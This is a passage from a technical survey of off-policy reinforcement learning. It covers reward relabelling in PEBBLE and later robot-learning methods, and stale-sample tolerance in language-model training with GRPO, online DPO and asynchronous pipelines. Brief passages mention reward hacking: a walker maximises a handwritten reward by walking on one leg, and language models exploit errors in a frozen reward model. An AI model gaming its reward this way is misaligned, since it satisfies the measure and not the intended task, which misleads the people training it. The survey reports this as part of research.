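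Later theory partly supports that choice. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* shows that the benefit of more data outweighs the error from reusing old data without correction when two conditions hold. The number of recent policies supplying the data must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of updates, and the policy must change slowly enough that those older policies resemble the current one. Discriminator-Actor-Critic draws on everything in its buffer, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

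*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) avoids the approximation by rewriting the original objective so that it no longer needs samples from the current policy. But according to *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, the rewritten objective is harder to optimise in practice.

Two other changes helped keep training stable. The first was a gradient penalty on the discriminator, which can easily overfit when it trains on a buffer. Blondé and colleagues later found this kind of smoothness penalty essential. The second was a learned reward for the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so most rewards are negative (at D = 0.02, a step earns −3.9). Negative rewards give the agent an incentive to end the episode early, and the learned reward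 removes it.

GAIL's reward has the opposite bias because it is always positive. Kostrikov and colleagues showed this with an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every step. On Hopper, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's return without any demonstrations, because staying upright earned more reward. Good scores on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent has coped with a changing reward, unless the system handles the ends of episodes properly.

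Kostrikov and colleagues report that their system, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of ten on average. It outperformed GAIL on every standard robot task within the first million steps, with ten runs per task. The saving from off-policy training was at least as large as TD3's saving over PPO with a fixed reward. Some of it came from replacing TRPO in particular, since on one task GAIL needed 25 million steps with TRPO and about 10 million with PPO. Discriminator-Actor-Critic was still about ten times as efficient as either version of GAIL on that task.

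## PEBBLE and the relabelling of stored experience, 2021

The two off-policy systems of 2018 recomputed a transition's reward each time they sampled the transition. PEBBLE, the preference-learning system that Lee and colleagues built around SAC, stores rewards in the replay buffer and overwrites all of them whenever the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues also trained the same off-policy agent with and without corrected rewards, a comparison that the earlier work had left out.

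### How PEBBLE works

For a simulated walker, a run goes through these steps:

1. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent explores without any labels. It earns a reward for reaching states unlike those already in the buffer.
2. A teacher compares pairs of 50-step clips. Labelling sessions take place every 20,000 steps, with 140 comparisons each if the total budget is 1,400.
3. The system refits the reward model, a set of three networks, to all the comparisons so far.
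4. The new reward model scores every transition in the buffer, and these scores replace the old rewards.
5. The agent collects new steps, which the system stores with the current model's scores, and SAC trains on random batches from the buffer. At the next session, the system returns to step 2.

The exploration phase makes the first labels more useful. An untrained walker mostly twitches and falls, so its clips are hard to judge and cover few kinds of movement. During exploration, the reward for a state *s* is

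$$r = \log \lVert s - s^k \rVert$$

where $s^k$ is its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states. A posture at a distance of 2 from that neighbour earns 0.69, while one at a distance of 0.1 earns −2.3. PEBBLE then divides this reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation.

The rewards stored during exploration measure novelty, so an agent can't learn to walk from them. Relabelling replaces them with the reward model's scores. The stored transitions still describe the physics correctly, so the agent can then use them to learn to walk. PPO can also start from a policy that has explored, but it will already have discarded the data from that exploration.

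The published algorithm keeps the policy and buffer from the exploration phase but not the critic, which estimates future novelty and so would be badly out of date. After that, the critic carries over between sessions and must adapt to each new reward model. If SAC makes one update per step, as is usual, the critic has 20,000 updates to adapt before the next session. The target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at every second update, so it closes about two thirds of a gap in 400 updates, a small fraction of the time between sessions. Changes in distant rewards take longer to spread through the value estimates.

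PEBBLE also keeps every reward between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the true return under any version of the reward model is therefore between −100 and 100, which limits how much a refit can change what the critic has to learn.

### The cost of rescoring the buffer

Suppose there are *n* sessions, *K* steps apart, and the buffer keeps every step. The first session rescores *K* transitions, the second 2*K*, and so on, for a total of

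$$K\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{K\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

The table applies this to three of PEBBLE's settings. The last column assumes one SAC update per step.

| Task and label budget | Sessions | Steps between sessions | Transitions rescored | Transitions SAC draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,400 | 10 | 20,000 | 1.1 million | 205 million |
| Quadruped, 1,400 | 20 | 20,000 | 4.2 million | 410 million |
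| Robot arm sweeping an object, 50,000 | 391 | 4,800 | 368 million | 961 million |

Scoring a transition takes a forward pass through three networks, so relabelling requires about 3.3 million passes on the walker. Scoring transitions as SAC draws them, as Ibarz and colleagues did with DQN, would require more than 600 million. The two approaches need about the same amount of computation in the Atari system because DQN used each transition only about eight times. PEBBLE's SAC draws 1,024 transitions per update on the walker, so it uses each one about a thousand times.

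Relabelling loses much of this advantage when sessions are frequent, because the number of passes it needs grows with the square of the number of sessions. In the sweeping task it takes about 1.1 billion passes, more than a third of the number needed to score at every draw. A fixed-size buffer would limit this growth.

### Matching SAC on the true reward

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite: a walking biped, a running two-legged cheetah and a walking quadruped. They ran each condition ten times. A scripted teacher answered the comparisons using the true reward, which was hidden from PEBBLE. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward in all three tasks.

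The comparison method, Preference PPO, was the 2017 approach of Christiano and colleagues with PPO as its learning algorithm. Even with 1,400 or 2,100 labels, it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. Each method was compared with its own algorithm trained on the true reward, so SAC's faster learning alone does not explain this result.

Christiano and colleagues had adjusted their entropy bonus to encourage exploration while the reward changed, but Preference PPO had no entropy bonus. PEBBLE still encouraged exploration because it used SAC, which rewards varied actions by design. Lee and colleagues did not test Preference PPO with an entropy bonus, so the missing bonus may partly explain why Preference PPO performed worse than PEBBLE.

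The experiments also included six tasks from Meta-world, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. The arm had to open a window or a door, open or close a drawer, press a button, or sweep an object into a target, with randomised starting and goal positions. PEBBLE matched SAC on every task and did better than Preference PPO, which had at least as many labels. But the budgets ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 labels. The 2017 contractors labelled about 1,000 an hour, so the largest budget would take one person about 50 hours.

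The trials with human teachers were much smaller. Lee and colleagues gave the labels themselves and spent at most an hour on each experiment. They used 50 labels to teach a cart to swing a pole, 200 to teach the quadruped to wave a front leg, and 50 to teach the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. Teaching the Hopper to do backflips in 2017 had required 900 labels, but the two agents have no common score, so it is unclear whether they did them equally well.

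In another trial, the walker trained on the handwritten reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human labels, the walker learned to use both legs. The scripted teacher could not have corrected this, because it compared clips using the same handwritten reward.

### Which part of PEBBLE helped

PEBBLE differed from Preference PPO in its learning algorithm, exploration phase and choice of clips for labelling. Several further experiments help separate the effects of these differences.

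| Change | Where Lee and colleagues tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling added to SAC | Quadruped, 1,400 labels | Large improvement |
| Exploration added to SAC with relabelling | Quadruped, 1,400 labels | Faster learning and a better final result |
| Exploration added to Preference PPO | All three movement tasks | Improvement on the quadruped and the walker |
| Uncertain pairs chosen instead of random ones | All three movement tasks | Improvement on the quadruped only |

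The relabelling experiment is the most direct evidence here that outdated labels harm an off-policy agent. Lee and colleagues skipped the exploration phase and compared SAC with and without correction of the stored rewards. They report learning curves from ten runs but no summary scores.

Outdated rewards can keep harming training after labelling ends. The quadruped had 20 labelling sessions, so its reward model stopped changing after about 400,000 steps. Without relabelling, if the buffer kept every step, half of its rewards at step 800,000 would still have come from earlier models, and SAC would have kept training on them.

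Exploration helped both algorithms, so it cannot explain all of PEBBLE's lead over Preference PPO. On the quadruped, PPO presumably benefited from more varied clips and a better starting policy, while PEBBLE could also train on the exploration data. The experiments don't show how much this extra data contributed.

To choose clips, PEBBLE draws a large batch of random pairs and keeps those for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair whose total scores differ by 0.1 gets a prediction of 52%, and a pair whose scores differ by 3 gets 95%, so PEBBLE would ask about the first pair. Choosing pairs this way helped on the quadruped but made no difference on the walker or the cheetah. Choosing them by the disagreement between the three reward networks, as Preference PPO did, worked about as well.

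*B-Pref* later gave both methods the exploration phase and the disagreement rule, and tuned their settings separately for each task. The main remaining difference was that PEBBLE used SAC with relabelling and the other method used PPO. PEBBLE still did better on most of the four tasks, especially the two with a robot arm. This result is stronger evidence for off-policy learning than the original comparison, though the PPO agent again had no entropy bonus.

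### Whether wasted steps also waste labels

Lee and colleagues argue that on-policy methods use labels poorly because they need so many environment steps. But extra steps don't by themselves require extra labels, so slow learning wastes labels only if people provide them before the agent shows the behaviour they need to judge.

The schedule in *B-Pref* makes this likely. On the walker and the quadruped, PPO had ten labelling sessions 32,000 steps apart, so it received its last labels after about 320,000 steps. PEBBLE received its last labels after about 200,000 steps on the walker and 300,000 on the quadruped. On HalfCheetah with a fixed reward, as described earlier, PPO needed 950,000 steps to reach a threshold that SAC reached after 115,000. At those rates, a PPO agent would receive its last label about a third of the way to the threshold, while a SAC agent would still be receiving labels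 after reaching it.

The reward model would then have to score skilled behaviour that nobody had compared, as in the 2017 runs with labels only at the start. Spreading the same number of labels over PPO's longer run might avoid this, but *B-Pref* did not test that.

One experiment varied PEBBLE's labelling schedule by halving or doubling the size of the first session while keeping the total number of labels the same. Neither change brought a large gain on most tasks. This suggests moderate shifts in timing matter little for a fast learner, but it doesn't show how they would affect a slow one.

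So when labels follow a fixed schedule of steps, an algorithm that needs more steps to learn can also use more labels. The experiments don't show that on-policy learning inherently needs more labels.

### Teachers who make mistakes

*B-Pref* also tested how the two methods cope with imperfect answers. It used six simulated teachers:

- One always prefers the clip with the higher true reward.
- One follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it prefers a clip that is better by 0.8 only 69% of the time.
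- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- One skips pairs in which both clips are poor.
- One calls a tie when the two clips are almost equally good.
- One gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each earlier step counts for 10% less than the one after it, so the last seven of 50 steps carry about half the weight.

Both PEBBLE and the PPO version often did badly with the second and third teachers, who can prefer the worse clip. Relabelling does not protect against their wrong answers. If those answers train the reward model to score a shuffle too highly, relabelling applies that error to every shuffle in the buffer.

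*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) gives scores for the same kinds of teachers, as a share of the performance reached on the true reward. When a teacher who made mistakes replaced the perfect one, PEBBLE's score fell from 0.85 to 0.76 in one setting and from 0.74 to 0.61 in another, while the PPO version's score fell by between 0.08 and 0.12 in five settings. These results give no sign that either method is much more sensitive to mistakes than the other, and the uncertainty in PEBBLE's scores is larger than the drops.

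Ties raised PEBBLE's score in both settings, from 0.85 to 0.88 and from 0.74 to 0.84. *B-Pref* likewise found that a teacher who declared ties or skipped poor pairs could be more useful on the quadruped than one who always chose the better clip. A tie keeps the reward model's scores for two nearly equal clips close, whereas a forced choice pushes them apart.

### Labels spent on old behaviour

PEBBLE also selects the clips it shows people from its replay buffer, so labels can go to movements that the agent has stopped making. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this is why elaborate rules for choosing clips often do little better than random choice.

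Hu and colleagues showed the problem in a small navigation task, where an agent had to cross a square to a goal and the teacher gave only eight labels. Random choice and the disagreement rule both tended to select clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned considerably better when the teacher compared only recent clips. In the walker and cheetah tasks, Hu and colleagues also found that the actions in the clips PEBBLE selected had a low probability under the current policy.

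Suppose the walker now walks upright but with uneven steps. Comparing two early falls may improve the reward model's scores for falling, and those may even be its most uncertain scores. But the agent learns more about what to change next from a comparison of two recent strides.

Hu and colleagues support this with an error bound. If the reward model is wrong by ε on average over the steps the current policy takes, and the critic is wrong by α relative to that model, then the error in the critic's values is at most

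$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can therefore increase the error in the values by as much as 1. The bound covers only what the current policy does, so it doesn't guarantee accurate scores for other actions the policy might switch to.

Their method, QPA, changes PEBBLE in three ways. It usually selects clips for labelling at random from the latest ten episodes. It draws half of each SAC batch from these recent episodes and half from the whole buffer. It cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair and gives each the original pair's label. QPA still relabels the whole buffer after every change to the reward model, because half of each batch comes from the whole buffer.

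The table shows the average final results of five runs, as returns except in the last row, which gives success rates.

| Task and labels | SAC, true reward | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking, 100 | 949 | 389 | 803 |
| Cheetah running, 100 | 812 | 521 | 653 |
| Quadruped walking, 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 670 |
| Humanoid standing, 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 467 |
| Arm opening a door, 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 84% |

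QPA had the higher average in every row, but the quadruped's returns varied by about 300 between runs, and the gap on the door task was small compared with the variation. On the walker and cheetah tasks, using recent clips improved PEBBLE considerably even without the other two changes. Taking 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole buffer made QPA worse.

Recent experience also helped the critic. QPA did worse without extra recent transitions in each batch, and it worked about as well when they made up 80% of the batch as when they made up 50%. Choosing clips from a window of 50 episodes gave no improvement on the running quadruped, probably because the window included too much old behaviour. Clips from a very small window, however, may be too similar to be worth comparing.

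Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods don't have this mismatch, because the clips they offer for labelling come from recent behaviour. Lee and colleagues leave this advantage in feedback efficiency out of their argument. QPA gives an off-policy agent much of the same advantage while letting it keep its stored experience.

Labels that follow the agent closely could make it harder to train a new agent on the same reward model later, the problem that McKinney and colleagues studied. QPA's results show that its labels help the current agent, but they do not show that its reward model would work for another.

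### Relabelling in later methods

Many later methods, including SURF and MRN, build on PEBBLE. SURF adds the reward model's confident predictions as extra labels, and MRN also uses the critic's performance to train the reward model. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still relabels the entire buffer after each reward update, but it uses TD3 instead of SAC and focuses on two errors that relabelling does not correct.

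One is overconfidence in the reward model, which can keep stretching its scores without new labels. STAR softens each label by giving the preferred clip a target probability of 1 − ε. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap:

$$R_A - R_B = \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The gap is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. *B-Pref* had found little benefit from a similar change when 10% of the answers were wrong. Bai and colleagues found a larger benefit when labels were scarce. The best ε was larger for tasks with around 100 labels than for tasks with more.

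The other error is overestimation by the critic. STAR trains an additional critic that relies only on actions in the buffer, so it cannot assign a high value to an action the agent has never tried. A penalty keeps the policy close to the actions this critic favours. On the cheetah task, SURF's critic overestimated the true return by 32% and MRN's by 25%, compared with 7% for STAR. These figures combine errors in the critic with errors in the reward model, because the comparison uses the true reward.

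Across six tasks with 100 to 4,000 labels, PEBBLE reached 53% of SAC's performance on the true reward and STAR reached 94%. With 100 labels on the cheetah, STAR's return was 714, and it fell to 492 without the two additions. Correcting old labels is therefore not enough when the reward model has little data.

Bai and colleagues note that relabelling takes more computation as the buffer grows. For tasks with a limited set of actions, such as box-pushing puzzles, they store experience as a graph of states connected by actions. If the agent repeats a transition, the method increases a counter instead of storing another copy, so the reward model scores the transition only once. The method also updates later states before earlier ones, which helps a changed reward spread more quickly to the actions that lead to it.

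## Language models trained on older samples under a fixed reward

PEBBLE had to relabel its buffer because its reward model kept changing. Developers of language models usually avoid this problem by fixing the reward before reinforcement learning starts. They still have a reason to train on older samples, because generating responses takes a long time. Under a fixed reward the labels stay correct, so any harm from older samples comes from the fact that an earlier version of the model generated them.

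### One response, one score

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the model. A rollout is one complete response, which usually gets a single reward at the end, so a response of 1,000 tokens usually has 1,000 actions and one reward.

The model has to generate these tokens one after another, whereas training can process a finished response all at once. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, say that generation takes up most of the training time in GRPO, a widely used algorithm described below. But Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, timed GRPO on five models and found that generation took between 37% and 67% of the hours.

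### Reward models that stop changing

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), an early model trained to follow instructions, used a pipeline that became standard. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, describe it. Developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons, much as in the 2017 loop, but then they freeze it. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the frozen reward model scores them, and PPO updates the language model before it writes the next batch. Training maximises

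$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x, y) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\text{init}) \,\big]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and $\pi_\text{init}$ the model before reinforcement learning. The KL term penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, which limits how much it can exploit errors in the reward model. It doesn't remove the risk of reward hacking that Ibarz and colleagues found with frozen reward models in Atari games. The penalty does depend on the current policy, but the system can recompute it from the stored text.

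Training on mathematics and programming problems often needs no reward model, because a program can check the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Noukhovitch and colleagues gave a response a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. Such a rule, like a frozen reward model, gives the same response the same score throughout training.

### GRPO

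GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, is a variant of PPO without a critic. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm turns their scores into advantages by comparing them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score for that prompt and σ is the standard deviation of the scores.

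Suppose the model tries a problem four times and only the first answer is correct. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective with a separate importance weight for each token.

If all four answers are wrong or all four are correct, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. In Yoo and colleagues' runs, only 34% of groups had mixed scores with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 49% with a 4-billion-parameter model.

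Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't affect P3O's updates, but changing their scale does. GRPO subtracts the mean score for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation, so neither change affects its updates. It also has no critic that could go out of date. GRPO should therefore avoid two of the problems that a changing reward model causes, though experiments with a fixed reward can't confirm this.

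A stored advantage can go out of date even when the score it was computed from does not. If the policy improves until it solves the same problem three times out of four, the advantage of a correct answer should be only +0.58. Training on the stored +1.73 then gives that answer three times as much weight as it should have.

Language models train on old responses when generation overlaps with training, so that each response is used once but after a delay, or when the system replays responses it has already used. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes the two by calling a batch fresh if no update has used it yet, even if an older policy generated it. Overlap shortens a run without reducing the number of responses. Replay can reduce the number of responses a model needs, but it adds training computation.

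### Generating one batch while training on another

In synchronous training, generation stops while the model trains, and training waits until the last response is complete. The wait is especially long for models that use tools. *MOLT* (2026), a report on a training framework for such models, notes that one attempt may finish in seconds while another waits minutes for a tool.

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran generation and training simultaneously on separate graphics cards. While the trainer processes one batch, the generator produces the next with the latest weights, so the trainer always works on responses from one step earlier. If generation takes 40 seconds and training takes 80, each update takes 120 seconds in a synchronous system and 80 in an overlapping one. The generator is still idle half the time, as it was in their runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

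The first experiment tested how much delay different algorithms could tolerate. A model with 410 million parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts, using rewards from a fixed reward model. The system generated N batches of 512 responses at once and then made one update on each batch, so the last update in a round used responses from a policy N − 1 updates old. Every run had 256 updates, so a run at N = 64 had four rounds of generation.

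PPO did best at N = 1 and almost as well at N = 2, but its results got worse as N increased further. The researchers also plotted the model's win rate over human-written summaries against its distance from its starting point. The results for every N lay on the same curve, so stale samples seem to have slowed PPO's progress without changing the trade-off between win rate and distance.

Online DPO (direct preference optimization) tolerated old samples much better. It writes two responses to each prompt, and the reward model determines which is better ($y_+$) and which is worse ($y_-$). The algorithm then widens the margin

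$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\pi_\text{init}(y_+)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_-)}{\pi_\text{init}(y_-)} \right]$$

by minimising −log(1/(1 + e^−m)). At N = 64, it was the only method tested that still learned a reasonable amount. PPO and RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE, both lost much of their performance under delay.

Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect that comparing two responses makes training more tolerant of old samples. Having two responses isn't enough, because supervised training on the better of the two also did badly with old samples. The form of the loss may also explain this tolerance. A pair's influence on the update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so an old pair hardly affects the policy once the policy separates the two responses clearly. In the earlier two-action example, by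 contrast, an old A2C batch kept pushing the policy with the same force however far the policy had moved.

Larger policies also lost less performance when trained on older samples. The policy with 2.8 billion parameters came close to the best result even at N = 64. Using a larger reward model did not have this effect.

The overlapping system used online DPO with a delay of one step. The researchers trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 responses. Overlap cut the training time by 38%, and GPT-4o preferred the chatbot's answers to human-written ones in 57.2% of cases both with and without overlap. On GSM8K, training took 129 minutes with overlap and 218 without it, and accuracy was 52.6% and 52.2% respectively. The paper describes the GSM8K training as 68% faster because it compares speeds, but training time fell by 41%, close to the chatbot's 38%.

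Overlap accounted for only part of the savings. In the summarisation runs, the overlapping system generated text with a specialised library, while the synchronous system used a much slower general one. Both chatbot systems used the fast library, but the synchronous one left either its one generating card or its seven training cards idle at any moment. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous software would probably outperform their setup.

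Overlap didn't reduce the number of responses generated, but the researchers also tried reusing each batch for two or three updates. The two smaller models then won more comparisons for the same number of responses, but they moved further from the starting model. Generating more responses to reduce training also worked. The researchers generated four responses per prompt and trained only on the best and worst, which let them make half as many updates. The 2.8-billion-parameter run finished about 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous one, but it also moved further from the starting model.

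### Four large stages of generation

PPO learned little from four rounds of generation in the summarisation task. Tian and colleagues got GRPO to work with four rounds over a much longer run of 4,096 updates. Their method, μ-GRPO, makes 1,024 updates per round. Standard GRPO, as they define it, makes about four, so the same run would take 1,024 rounds.

In each of μ-GRPO's four stages, the current policy generates eight responses to each of 32,768 prompts. The system stores them with the probability of every token, then trains on them without generating more. Systems that switch frequently between generation and training keep the data structures used for training in memory during generation, which leaves less room for generating responses in parallel. With only four stages, μ-GRPO can clear that memory before each round of generation. Both methods generate about a million responses and use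 each one once, so μ-GRPO takes less time but uses about the same number of samples.

Running GRPO this way without other changes lowered accuracy by four to nine points. As the policy moved away from the policy that generated the responses, more importance weights fell outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, and clipping removed those tokens from the update. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to 0 to 5, the model learned well at first, but its performance later collapsed.

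They traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages. Normally, clipping stops updates from reducing a token's probability once its weight falls below 0.8. With a lower limit of 0, updates can keep reducing it for the rest of the stage. If the old policy chose a token with probability 0.5 and the current one chooses it with probability 0.00004, its weight is 0.00008, so it has almost no effect on the update. But the next token may have a weight of 1 and count fully, even though the current policy would almost never write the text before it.

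This limitation of single-step weights is acceptable in PPO when policy changes are small. Removing the tokens after those with tiny weights prevented the collapse, but removing only the tokens with tiny weights did not.

μ-GRPO therefore has a veto. If any token in a negative-advantage response has a weight below 0.0001, that whole response drops out of the update. On average, this removed between 0.2% and 4% of all tokens, depending on the model. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, and total training time.

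| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per round | GRPO, 1,024 per round | μ-GRPO, 1,024 per round | Hours, standard GRPO | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

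The abstract reports that μ-GRPO trains about twice as fast as standard GRPO, but the average speed-up over these models is 1.53 times. Only Qwen3-8B trained more than twice as fast, and it was also the only model on which μ-GRPO scored lower than standard GRPO, by two points. On a programming task, μ-GRPO similarly took 45.7 hours instead of 98.9 and reached an accuracy of 38.6% instead of 39.3%. With μ-GRPO, DeepSeek-7B reached standard GRPO's accuracy 2.2 times as fast, but its complete run took only 17% less time.

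With the same 4,096 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 45.7% with one stage, 46.1% with two, 48.0% with four and 47.3% with eight. Even with correct labels and the veto, the model benefited from responses written by a more recent policy.

Tian and colleagues also combined their changes with overlapping generation and training. Allowing responses to be up to 1,024 updates old cut the share of time the trainer spent waiting from 24% to less than 1%, and total time from 22.3 hours to 17.4. Accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO with responses at most four updates old.

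### Replay with an age limit

Yoo and colleagues reuse responses to learn more from each one, keeping individual responses in a buffer for up to ten training steps. Each update uses all the new responses from groups with mixed scores, plus half as many from the buffer. A response is therefore used about 1.5 times on average, compared with hundreds of times for a transition in single-robot SAC.

The chance of drawing an old response is proportional to the square root of the absolute value of its advantage. In the earlier group of four, the one correct answer is about 1.7 times as likely to be drawn as each wrong one. This favours rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones. The stored advantages aren't updated after the model writes the responses, so they can be too large or too small by the time the responses are reused. The age limit restricts this error without correcting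 it.

The researchers compared their method with GRPO and with two simpler forms of replay. Both simpler forms stored whole groups of responses instead of single responses, and drew the whole batch from a single pool of new and old responses, so some new responses could go unused. One chose groups at random, and the other favoured groups with the most varied scores. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

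| Method | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 11.18 ± 0.19 | 15.86 ± 0.10 | 27.77 ± 0.98 |
| Naive replay, random | 11.30 ± 0.17 | 15.77 ± 0.41 | 26.94 ± 1.70 |
| Naive replay, varied scores first | 11.43 ± 0.38 | 15.80 ± 0.40 | 25.95 ± 0.86 |
| Prioritised replay with all new responses | 11.79 ± 0.25 | 16.46 ± 0.18 | 29.43 ± 2.25 |

The gain of 1.66 points on the largest model is smaller than the variation between runs of the new method. The two smaller models gained only about 0.6 points, but these gains are larger relative to the variation between their runs. A single run of a model with 8 billion parameters showed no gain.

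Keeping all the new responses was important for larger models. When Yoo and colleagues kept their priority rule but drew new and old responses from one pool, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 23.5%, about three points below GRPO without replay. The age limit also mattered. In single runs with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy was 16.5% with a limit of one step, 16.6% with ten steps and 15.3% with 60. Older responses therefore added almost nothing to average accuracy, but they raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in several attempts from 29.6% to 32.4%.

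With replay, each step still generates as many new responses as GRPO does, and training on the old ones adds computation, so the researchers compared the 4-billion-parameter runs after equal amounts of training computation. The replay model was then 0.75 points ahead on four competition benchmarks, after training on 86% as many prompts as GRPO. By the end of its run, it was about two points ahead but had used 29% more training computation than GRPO. Replay can therefore reduce generation, but the measured reduction is modest.

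Yoo and colleagues make no claim about learned reward models. If the reward model changed during training, the system would have to rescore the replayed response's whole group, because the response's advantage depends on every score in the group. It would also have to rescore groups that it had discarded because all their scores were equal.

### How many updates of delay training can tolerate

Large training systems often limit delay. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared delay settings of 4 and 8 steps, found no difference in performance and adopted 8. Its system sends each new version of the weights to the generators immediately, even in the middle of a response. This sped up training and raised the performance that the model could eventually reach, compared with alternating between long phases of generation and training.

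In *PipelineRL* (2025), conventional training remained stable with up to 32 updates per round of generation. With continuous weight updates, some tokens were very old, but the data as a whole stayed about as close to the current policy as in conventional training with eight updates per round. The age of the oldest tokens can therefore overstate how far a batch is from the current policy.

A long response may start under one version of the policy and finish several versions later. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that excludes tokens over a maximum age from the update but keeps the rest of the response if enough of it is recent. The system therefore doesn't discard hours of work on a long task just because the earliest tokens are too old.

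Special corrections allow longer delays. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that training becomes unstable after the effective sample size falls, as a few responses with large importance weights dominate the update. Its method lowers the learning rate when this happens, and the paper reports stable training with a delay of 128 steps.

The learning rate matters because it determines how far the policy moves during the delay. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied both the learning rate and S, the number of updates between transfers of new weights to the generators, using plain GRPO on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Training stayed stable when S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above. With S = 8, training was stable at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, but with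 S = 16 the rate had to be halved.

A lower learning rate could also only delay the collapse. The unstable Llama runs collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷, whatever the value of S. Some of them improved for a long time first, so a short test could have made an unstable setting look safe.

These limits don't carry over to other setups. Song and colleagues saw plain GRPO collapse at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with only eight updates between transfers. Tian and colleagues used the same learning rate with 1,024 updates per round, and plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B levelled off at a lower accuracy without collapsing. Song and colleagues recommend choosing the delay and the learning rate together for each model, then testing them over the full length of the planned run.

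## Online training from preference labels at Google DeepMind, 2026

In the language-model experiments so far, researchers kept the reward fixed and tried to save time or generated responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system designed to save preference labels instead. It updates both its reward model and its language model after every 64 comparisons, so the reward changes throughout training. Although the system generates new responses for every update, it matched the usual pipeline with a frozen reward model while using less than a tenth as many labels.

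### Retraining in rounds

An earlier way to keep a reward model current was to retrain it in rounds. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward models became less reliable at high scores, probably because they had little training data there. The researchers therefore asked crowdworkers to compare responses from the best policy they could train. They added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and policy on the mixture, and repeated the process.

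They tested the benefit with two datasets of equal size. The first held about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The second held about 15,000 comparisons of such responses, 15,000 of responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 of responses from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the second dataset, so labels on newer models' responses were more useful on average.

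Preference labels were harder to predict for responses from the newest policies. A reward model trained on all the data agreed with people on 74% of comparisons from early models and 67% of those from the newest policies. Reinforcement learning made the policies' responses less varied, so the researchers collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), training in rounds has proved effective in Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models.

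### Four ways to use 200,000 labels

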